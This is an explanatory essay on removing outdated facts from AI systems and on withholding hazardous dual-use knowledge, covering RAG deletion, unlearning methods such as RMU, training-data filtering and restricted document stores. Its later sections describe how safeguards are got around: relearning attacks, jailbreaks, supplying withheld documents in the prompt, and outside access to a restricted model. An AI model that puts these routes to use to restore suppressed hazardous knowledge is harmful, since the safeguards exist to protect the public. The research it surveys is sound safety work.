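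Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record leaves an echo, because deleting it changed the top five results more than deleting a similar record did. But the deleted record was the top result, so removing it always lets a new one into the top five, while the similar record was outside the top five and removing it could hardly change them. Rebuilding the whole index did not remove the effect, which suggests that it mostly reflects the record's absence rather than a trace of it.

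Deleted entries can still affect search quality. Many indexes link each vector to its neighbours, and a search follows those links. *Beyond Output Filtering* (2026) reports that one index in Faiss, a search library, kept scoring deleted vectors and left them out only of the results. The deleted text can't reach the model this way. But when the deletions clustered in one region of the index, a method that skipped deleted vectors and repaired the links found 4.3 to 42.2 percentage points more of the ten best matches. A hospital that withdraws most of its guidelines on one subject should therefore rebuild the index, or the search may miss their replacements.

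Copies are a bigger problem. The children's ward may have its own PDF of the guideline, and a slide from a training day may show the same table. A handout for nurses may list 200 mg for a child who weighs 20 kg, which is the old dose, but not include the phrase "10 mg per kilogram". A search for identical files finds the PDF, and a search for the phrase probably finds the slide. To find the handout, the pharmacist has to search by meaning or ask a nurse who remembers it.

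Some documents need to quote the old dose. The notice that withdraws the guideline has to say which dose is unsafe, and deleting the notice would remove the best explanation of the change. But if the system splits the notice between the dose and the warning, the retriever could return the 10 mg dose without the warning. The pharmacist can reduce this risk by putting both in the same sentence.

Deleted documents can also come back. If the store copies a shared drive every night and the old file is still on it, the guideline will be back in the index the next morning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* says that a check on deletion must cover re-imported files, aliases, paraphrases, overlapping passages and old snapshots. It also calls for testing the system's answers with and without retrieval. The pharmacist could do a rough version of this check in an afternoon by asking for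 the dose in twenty different ways and reading the retriever's log each time.

### Correcting the weights

The vendor can correct the weights by training a new model without the old guideline and the pages that repeat it, which is slow and very expensive. If the hospital had fine-tuned its own model on its guidelines, it would face a smaller version of the same problem. As *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out, deleting a training record prevents its future use but doesn't show whether the existing model still reflects it.

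The proposed audit starts by retraining some models without the deleted records, so the evaluator knows how a model behaves when the records are really gone. It also measures how much a model changes after routine updates, so the evaluator doesn't mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an unlearning method. The evaluator does the retraining only once, when validating the audit, rather than for every deletion, but few hospitals could afford even that.

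A developer can also edit facts directly in the model's weights. ROME, the method in the GPT-J editing experiment, overwrites one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT edits many at once. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that changing or removing facts in the weights often reduces the model's general ability. Unlearning methods, which developers also use on hazardous knowledge, have similar side effects. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tested NPO, one of the best of these methods, in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. The model lost some general ability, and methods of this kind also tended to erase related facts. A vendor who edited the old dose would therefore have to check the doses of similar drugs afterwards.

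### Keeping text out of the weights from the start

Because text is hard to remove from the weights, a developer can try to decide before training which text might later need to be removed. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *SILO Language Models* to address copyright and privacy concerns. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on text with little legal risk, such as court opinions, old books and freely licensed code. They kept riskier text, including copyrighted books, news and emails, in a separate store that the model used only when it ran. If an author objects, the operator can delete that author's text from the store, one example at a time if necessary, and it will not contribute to any later prediction.

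They tried two ways of using the store. One is the word-by-word lookup from the Enron email experiment. The other puts a retrieved block of text in the prompt, much as current RAG systems do. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model chooses between, so lower is better. They compared the results with Pythia's, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text.

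| Text | SILO, no store | SILO, word-by-word lookup | SILO, text in the prompt | Pythia, no store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

On average, word-by-word lookup closed most of the gap with Pythia:

(19.0 − 12.0) ÷ (19.0 − 11.3) ≈ 91%

Putting retrieved text in the prompt closed only 27% of the gap. This result is discouraging for ordinary RAG, but the model was small and received only one block of text at a time, and current models are much better at reading what they retrieve. The comparison also slightly favored the store, because each store contained text of the same kind as the test, and Pythia also improved when given one. Both methods made the model considerably slower.

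To test opting out, Min and colleagues measured how well SILO predicted each of the seven Harry Potter books when the other six were in the store. The average perplexity was 12.9. After they removed all the Harry Potter books, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 the model scored with no store. Removing the books therefore eliminated most of the store's benefit for this text, without any retraining.

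SILO sorts text by licence, however, and the same fact can appear under several licences. A government report in the low-risk training data could state the 10 mg dose, and the model would learn it no matter how carefully the operator managed the store.

### Models trained to look facts up

Zhao and colleagues at Cornell separated facts from the model's weights to reduce how many facts the weights hold. They called their design a Large Memory Language Model. Later papers use the name Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), which describes that aim better.

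They began by having GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model learned to do the same and marked the rest of the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts, each in the form

(entity, relation) → value

such as (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. In the training text, the researchers inserted a database lookup before each marked value. The model then trained as usual on predicting the next token, except that the training program ignored its predictions of the values:

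loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers every token xₜ that is not part of a looked-up value. Training therefore rewards the model for writing a good query and for continuing sensibly once it has the value, but never for guessing the value itself. When the finished model needs a birth date, it writes a query, the software inserts the closest match from the database, and the model carries on with the sentence.

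The largest LMLM had 382 million weights. When it wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama-2-7B, which has about 18 times as many weights. With the database switched off, the LMLM's share of supported claims fell to 12.8%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model's weights still held some facts. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing word, the model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. A model could get some answers right without knowing the fact, because T-REx counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the first five the model writes, and some of the missing words, such as a person's profession, are easy to guess.

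Deletion worked well on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. The model's answers about the deleted authors then did not differ significantly from those of a model that had never learned about them, though the statistical test could have missed a small difference. The model's general ability was unchanged, whereas negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, needed extra training and did more damage.

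Among models with 355 million weights, the LMLM did better than ordinary RAG on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse on T-REx (58.7% against 75.8%), perhaps because RAG retrieves whole Wikipedia passages, which cover more than single facts do. The LMLM's format also limits what it can store. Advice on when to stop a drug is harder to fit into it than a dose, which can be written as (drug, dose per kilogram) → 10 mg.

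Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues presented in July 2026, replaces written queries with a marker that the model emits. The software uses the model's internal state at the marker as the query vector. The values are short pieces of text copied from the source documents, and each links to its source. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million items, and one that also covers web pages has 2.2 billion.

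Co-LMLM, a model with 360 million weights and a database, answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. With the database off, it answered 0.7%, and an ordinary model trained on the same text answered 0.3%. A version of Co-LMLM trained on web pages reached 21.7%, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That is impressive for such a small model, but the comparison is uneven because the benchmark is meant to measure what models know from memory, and Co-LMLM had a database.

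As with the older design, switching off the database did not remove all of the model's factual knowledge. Co-LMLM still scored 27.4% on T-REx, below the ordinary model's 46.3%, and 18.7% on biographies, above the ordinary model's 10.0%. On TOFU, deleting items from the database again worked without extra training or a loss of general ability.

However, the looser format could make deletion more work. Every marked passage in the source text becomes an item, so a dose that appears in 50 documents can produce 50 items. The links make it easy to delete everything that came from the old guideline, but the pharmacist would still have to find the other 49 documents.

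### An audit of deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested in July 2026 whether deleting a fact from an LMLM's database really removes it from the answers. They used the 382-million-weight model that Zhao and colleagues had released, and asked it each question under three conditions:

- FULL: the fact is in the database, and the model can search.
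- DEL-ON: the fact is gone, but the model can still search.
- DEL-OFF: the fact is gone, and the model can't search.

Let f be a fact with the correct answer o, and let Y(f, c) be the model's answer under condition c. Parametric leakage means that the model gives the right answer from its weights:

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-OFF) = o, and 0 otherwise

Retrieval-mediated correctness means that the model gives the right answer only when it can search what is left of the database:

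R(f) = 1 if Y(f, DEL-ON) = o and Y(f, DEL-OFF) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

Averaging each quantity over all the deleted facts gives a rate. Comparing answers before and after deletion would show that the system still gives some of the same answers, but not whether those answers come from the weights or the database.

Besides the released database, Raeesi and Roed built twelve small ones, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. Whenever they deleted a fact, they also removed any entry that stated it under another name. They deleted 2,038 facts, some of which appeared in more than one database, and asked about each in six wordings, for 12,228 tests.

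Leakage from the weights was 0.11%, or about 14 answers. The other surviving answers came through the database, and their number depended heavily on what else it contained.

| Database | Contents | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts stored under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
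| Collision | Extra entries on the same subject with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Extra entries that lead to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

One of their examples is the capital of the United States. The Noise database contained these two entries:

(United States, Capital) → Washington, D.C.

(Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C.

Raeesi and Roed deleted the first. The second remained because its subject and relation are different, so it doesn't count as another name for the same fact. When the model looked up the capital, the search returned the seat of government as the closest match, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." If it can't give that answer with the search off, then L(f) = 0 and R(f) = 1, and the model rebuilt the deleted fact from a neighbouring entry rather than recalling it, just as the hospital's assistant could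 work out the old dose from the nurses' handout.

In the Collision database, the closest surviving entry gave the largest city, and the model answered "New York City". Both measures are 0 in this case, so it counts as a successful deletion even though the user gets a wrong answer. The equivalent error in the hospital would be giving the dose for a different drug. The search tool made such errors more likely because it returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough. An operator could turn that setting off.

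The percentages after deletion look small partly because the model was not very accurate before deletion. In the Noise databases, it originally answered about a third of the questions correctly, so 13.6% is equivalent to roughly two in five of those answers. The average also includes a set of questions about politicians on which the model scored zero even before deletion. Without that set, the Noise figure rises to about 20%. On direct questions about countries, 45.6% of the deleted facts survived.

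The leakage figure may be too low as well, since it counts only exact matches. With the search off, the model's answers in one set still contained 18% of the words in the correct answers, usually among other text. The same model scored 38.5% on T-REx without its database, which also suggests that its weights store more facts than the 0.11% implies, although T-REx uses different facts and a more generous measure. The result could also change with scale, since nobody has run this audit on a large model and the twelve custom databases held only 100 to 240 facts each.

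Raeesi and Roed conclude that whoever maintains the database mostly determines how complete a deletion is. They suggest automatically deleting every entry that is sufficiently similar to the target. That would be risky for the pharmacist, because the document most similar to the old guideline is probably the new one. Their other suggestion suits her better, which is to store each fact once and have entries under other names point to that record. If the ward's handouts took the dose from a single record, she would need to change it in only one place.

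### Deletion when the model already knows

The hospital's model is an ordinary model with a database attached, and nobody trained it to avoid memorising doses. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* notes that deleting something outside the model doesn't remove it from the weights. For the withdrawn dose, L(f) is probably 1, and nothing the pharmacist does to the database will change that.

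Replacing the guideline is therefore safer than deleting it, because the assistant then has something to use instead. After a deletion, it may decline to answer or fall back on the old dose. If the new guideline isn't ready, the pharmacist can add a short notice to the store, stating that the old dose is unsafe and that doctors should call the pharmacy.

She could also borrow the DEL-OFF condition by turning retrieval off and asking the assistant for the dose of every drug whose guideline has changed. If it gives the old dose for some drugs, it might tell doctors the same thing when the search fails. The hospital could have its software block any answer about those drugs that doesn't come with a retrieved passage.

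### Corrections that never arrived

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, documented a real version of the pharmacist's problem. When the European Union corrects a mistake in a published law, it issues a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original text unchanged. Anyone who collects only the original text for training data also collects the mistake. In one public dataset of legal texts, 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections that Gracia could check (95.5%) were missing, and the laws still contained the original errors. A dataset of scientific papers included about 12,200 retracted ones, and for 79% of them nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction.

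In October 2026, Gracia asked five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba 59 questions about serious errors in laws that had since been corrected, without giving them any documents. More than half of the answers matched neither the mistaken text nor the corrected one. Of the rest, 45% matched the mistaken text. On a 2011 regulation about plastics that touch food, all five models answered that a safety test was not mandatory, although the corrected text requires it. Only one of the 295 answers said that the model didn't know.

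These results need some caution. With so few questions, the true share of mistaken answers could plausibly be from 31% to 60%. Gracia could not show that the models had learned the errors from the datasets he examined. Claude, an AI model, did all the reading and judging, and a law student checked only some examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops tools in this area.

Other work on retractions supports the same conclusion, however. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In over 80% of cases, the models claimed that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct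 confidently repeating a claim that later work had invalidated.

Gracia does not report how long any correction took to reach a model, but his second experiment shows how quickly a correction can work in a prompt. He showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time. This was an easy test because the label nearly identifies the answer, but it is good evidence that labeling a new guideline with its date and a note that it replaces the old one would help.

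Much of the labelling already exists for scientific papers. Gracia drew a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Other researchers had cited 53% of these papers a year or more after the retraction, so people are slow to notice corrections too. Yet OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 as retracted. An operator could check its stored papers against OpenAlex every night, and remove or label nearly all of the retracted ones within a day of OpenAlex marking them.

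## Withholding hazardous knowledge instead of unlearning it

The hospital wants the old dose removed for everyone because it is wrong. Other knowledge, called dual-use, is correct and useful but also dangerous. For example, a virologist in the hospital's laboratory may need research on how influenza viruses adapt to new hosts, and some of that research could help someone start an outbreak. Deleting it everywhere would hinder the virologist's work, so a developer has to decide who should get it and how to keep it from everyone else.

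### Refusal, unlearning, filtering and withholding

Developers usually begin by training a model to refuse hazardous requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user can sometimes extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusal training. Unlearning aims to make the trained model unable to answer even when it doesn't refuse, and data filtering keeps the model from learning the material in the first place.

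Withholding starts by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data, but keeps them in a store from which the model can retrieve them for approved users. If a virologist with approval asks a question, the model bases its answer on those documents. A user without approval who asks the same question gets whatever the model can produce from its weights alone.

If a model's weights leak, filtering protects hazardous knowledge better than refusal training does. A thief can train the refusals away and use the knowledge still in the weights, but with a filtered model would also need the retrieval store or documents like those in it.

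### How RMU works

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) developed a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and a method for unlearning that knowledge. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Publishing dangerous questions would help people who want to do harm, so the questions in WMDP cover knowledge one step away from the dangerous kind. To check whether this knowledge is a good proxy, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. A low score is therefore a reasonable sign that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Helping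 with an attack also takes reasoning, so a model with a high score may still be unable to do it.

Their unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on the model's internal state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next for each token. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

forget = average over tokens t of hazardous text of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

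retain = average over tokens t of ordinary text of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

loss = forget + α · retain

h_new(t) is the internal state at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old(t) is the state at the same layer of an unmodified copy. Training changes only three layers. The vector u has a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the state along it, and α sets how much weight ordinary text gets. The first term pushes the state on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't use, and the second keeps the state unchanged on ordinary text, which comes from Wikipedia.

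The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance, while general knowledge scores dropped by only one or two points. Three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr left more of the hazardous knowledge in place and did much more damage elsewhere. But RMU also removed a lot of introductory virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to its targets, and the virologist would notice that loss. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn the chemistry because they were less sure that the benefits would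 outweigh the drawbacks.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the unlearned models still held the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could pick the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The researchers took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the information. In a test with only two prompts, an automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still wrote gibberish after 2,500.

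### Suppressed knowledge comes back

Later work contradicts them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a developer unlearns a set of forbidden facts. An attacker then trains the model on one part of the set and tests it on the other. If the facts had left the weights, training on one part should teach the model little about the other. Yet the attacker recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading methods were supposed to remove, according to a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger that the paper cites.

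Further training can also undo unlearning by accident. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that training on the forbidden subject weakens unlearning the most, but that training on unrelated material weakens it too. A hospital that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own discharge letters could restore some of the model's hazardous knowledge of virology, and would have no particular reason to check. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that this affects commercial models that customers can fine-tune as well as models with public weights.

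According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues ran the most comprehensive attack tests. They concluded that existing unlearning methods resist attack about as well as safety fine-tuning does, and that both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. This fits what researchers know about how facts are stored in the weights, since RMU changes three layers and a fact may have traces in many others.

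Some researchers have stopped trying to change the weights. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the model as it is and intervene while it runs. Beforehand, their software sorts the forbidden texts into topics and records the model's average internal state for each topic. When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the topics. If nothing matches, the main model answers as usual. If a topic matches, the software turns the main model's internal state h away from the direction v associated with that topic:

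h′ = (h − α·v) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − α·v‖

The fraction restores the original length of h, so that only its direction changes. This keeps later layers from breaking down.

On the computer security part of WMDP, the method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, slightly below RMU's 28.20%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Like a store, the list of topics is separate from the weights, so a developer can read it, add to it or reverse a mistake.

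But the knowledge is still in the model. Anyone with the weights can switch the gate off, so Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models whose weights stay private. Any question the gate misses reaches the unaltered model. In a test with invented authors, the gate caught 86% of the questions about forbidden material and reacted to only 1% of unrelated questions. When the researchers wrapped the forbidden questions in jailbreak prompts, it caught 74%. Those detection rates might be acceptable for protecting an author's privacy, but they are too low for serious hazards unless the developer has other safeguards.

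### Leaving the material out of training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learned hazardous material would resist tampering better. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructions and specialist material.

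The filter has two stages. The first flags every training document that contains at least two terms from a list, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from 24,453 documents on the kind of biology that WMDP covers. This stage caught 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the flagged documents and clears those it labels harmless. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

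The strong filter removes every document that contains the flagged terms, without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where the share removed falls to 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase, which suggests that the strong filter removed a good deal of harmless biology.

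A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also wrote a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models scored near chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful text.

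The filtered models did best at resisting attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the hazardous-topic documents for 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and report substantial resistance throughout. Earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The hospital could therefore probably fine-tune a filtered model on its discharge letters without accidentally restoring hazardous knowledge, which is a risk with an unlearned model.

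An attack of 10,000 steps is still small in absolute terms. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, which is an obstacle for an individual but not for a government.

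They measured no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But they tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and excluded virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with what the filter removes. The test therefore can't measure the loss for the virologist, who is the user most likely to be affected.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. It didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. Filtering seems to work better for some targets than others. When other groups filtered out toxic language, their models sometimes became easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests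 doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

### Filtering one token at a time

Removing a whole document because of one paragraph is wasteful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

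They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as a loss of computing power:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, document filtering caused a slowdown by a factor of about 30, and token removal by a factor of more than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

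The result for further training is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*. To restore the largest models' medical ability to the unfiltered level, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used. They had found it more than ten times as resistant to further training as the safeguards they compared it with. The two teams used different subjects, filters and measures of success, so neither result refutes the other, but the advantage of document filtering may depend heavily on the set-up. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, whichever method had suppressed the knowledge, and that this proportion fell fastest for RMU.

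Token removal made a model better at refusing, even though a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might fail to recognise dangerous questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

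Without refusal training, though, a filtered model doesn't necessarily indicate that it lacks the knowledge. When the researchers asked about dry lips, one model's answer was that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. The same could happen to the virologist if she used a filtered model without a store. She would need the model either to find the right document or to report that it has none.

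### The missing passage in the prompt

Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, which matters more for this subject than any other result on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from biology papers on hazardous topics and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

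Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers trained a model further on hazardous text before supplying the abstract, all the defences failed.

Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can connect it to any collection of documents, and the developer can't prevent that or find out about it. Filtering still forces an attacker to obtain the right documents, but it doesn't stop the model from reading them.

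The same result can be useful for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a developer could give the model access to databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. The virologist would apply, the developer would check who she is and where she works, and the retriever would then include the restricted documents in her searches. Everyone else would use the same model without access to those documents.

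In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed a different arrangement, with an unlearned model for the public and the unrestricted original for approved users. With an unrestricted model, the developer has to approve people for everything or build a separate set of limits for each of them. With a store, the developer could let the virologist search the influenza papers but nothing on nerve agents, log every document the system retrieves for her, and end her access the day she leaves the hospital. The developer could also check what the weights hold by asking the same questions with the store switched off, much as Raeesi and Roed did with deleted facts.

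The virologist may still not be satisfied. The test questions were trivial for anyone who had the abstract, but hers may require comparing a dozen papers that disagree and noticing which method each one used. A model trained on no virology may do this badly even with all twelve papers in its input. Yeh and Li's finding that Gemma3-27B made worse use of documents on questions it couldn't answer without them is consistent with this. The developer might have to leave a lot of ordinary virology in the training data and restrict only the most dangerous part, which is hard to define.

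### Ways around a restricted store

A user who isn't approved can bring the documents along. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe the general problem. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and x a question about the removed knowledge. For some added text p,

M(x) ≈ M′(p + x)

A prompt can reintroduce knowledge that a developer removed from a model. Shumailov et al. (2024) call this "ununlearning" and stress that it applies even to a model that never saw the material, so better unlearning or filtering of training data can't solve it. They conclude that developers will have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

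A developer that hosts its model could run a classifier like the one from *Deep Ignorance* on every uploaded file and block the restricted subjects for anyone without approval. This would make the store much harder to bypass, but the system would again depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. For example, the assistant might refuse to read a paper on an outbreak that a doctor uploads. Shumailov and colleagues also expect such filters to have limits, because whether a text is harmful can depend on the context.

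Another difficulty is that a refusal can itself reveal information. If the assistant tells a user that a question needs special approval, the user learns that the question is a useful one to pursue. A store that returns nothing, without explanation, to unapproved users would leak less but annoy honest users more.

Web search can also supply the missing documents, even if the user doesn't know which ones to look for. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model probably offers little extra help here, since a person could use the same search tool directly. They give no data for this, and an experiment by Suresh and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. The same search engine found far more of the relevant documents when a model directed it than when it ran once by itself. The experiment didn't compare the model with a human searcher, but a novice who doesn't know the right terms seems likely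 to benefit similarly, and may also need help understanding the papers.

The reply also weakens the case for filtering. Much of the filtered material came from the public web. If a person who can search gains little from a model that reads those pages, they would also have gained little from a model that had memorised them. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that filtering forces an attacker to find, choose and supply the material. A filtered model may be little help with that search because it doesn't recognise the specialist terms. This delays attackers somewhat and deters some of them. For a restricted store to achieve more than this, the developer would also have to restrict web search on the same subjects.

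A capable model might also work out what the developer withheld. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with an example about animals. Suppose a model defines a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as big, striped and able to gallop. A developer who wants to forbid tigers can remove the concept completely. But "big", "striped" and "cat" have to stay because the model needs them for other animals, so a user can bring the concept back by describing a tiger in those words.

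The paper reports no experiments, and its argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A model can reconstruct the concept of a tiger from its definition. But if it hasn't read the results of a particular laboratory study, it can at best guess which mutations a virus acquired there, because general biology doesn't determine the answer. Computer security is closer to the tiger example, because a model that reads code well can find a flaw by reasoning about the program, even if no document mentions it. Better reasoning will probably make withholding less effective over time in both fields, but much sooner in computer security.

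The virologist herself would object that withholding this knowledge hinders science. The block list in *Deep Ignorance* includes the word "pathogen", and doctors, farmers and water engineers all have ordinary reasons to read about pathogens. Token-level filtering removes less useful material, but it still removes some. A restricted store gives approved users access to the material, but somebody has to approve them. A large university hospital would get approved easily. A student, or a doctor in a small clinic in a country where the developer has no staff to check credentials, might never get access, and outbreaks often begin far from large hospitals.

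### What developers restrict today

Developers already give some users more access than others, but mostly by restricting what a model will do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore rates it "Critical" in computer security.

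Fortune (2026) reports that the broadly available version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model will do defensive work such as reviewing code but won't create exploits. OpenAI plans to give trusted users in its Daybreak programme more access later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher rate, the model didn't refuse about one attempt in twelve. For accounts that OpenAI considers riskier, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring covers more of the conversation. OpenAI warned that its safeguards may also flag legitimate work by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

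Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Mythos Preview. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says that in April the company gave the model to a dozen founding partners and then to about 40 more organisations, and that by June the programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The post adds that a group on Discord reached the model by guessing its web address, with the help of a contractor's access. If so, a restricted store would face the same risk, since anyone who gained the use of an authorised account could open it.

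The virologist would apply to a similar programme in biology, OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense. It offers a life-sciences model to vetted teams that work on defences against pandemics, including academic, non-profit and government-affiliated groups, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*.

In all of these accounts, approved users get a more capable or more permissive model, not a store of documents that the developer kept out of the weights. That makes sense for computer security, because nobody can store a flaw that hasn't been discovered, so the developer has to restrict the model's skill at finding flaws. A store would suit biology better, at least for results that a model can't derive.

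It is unclear whether any developer runs such a store. O'Brien and colleagues propose theirs as a possibility and name no one who has built it. Several leading developers have said they filter hazardous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a commercial model lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to share it.

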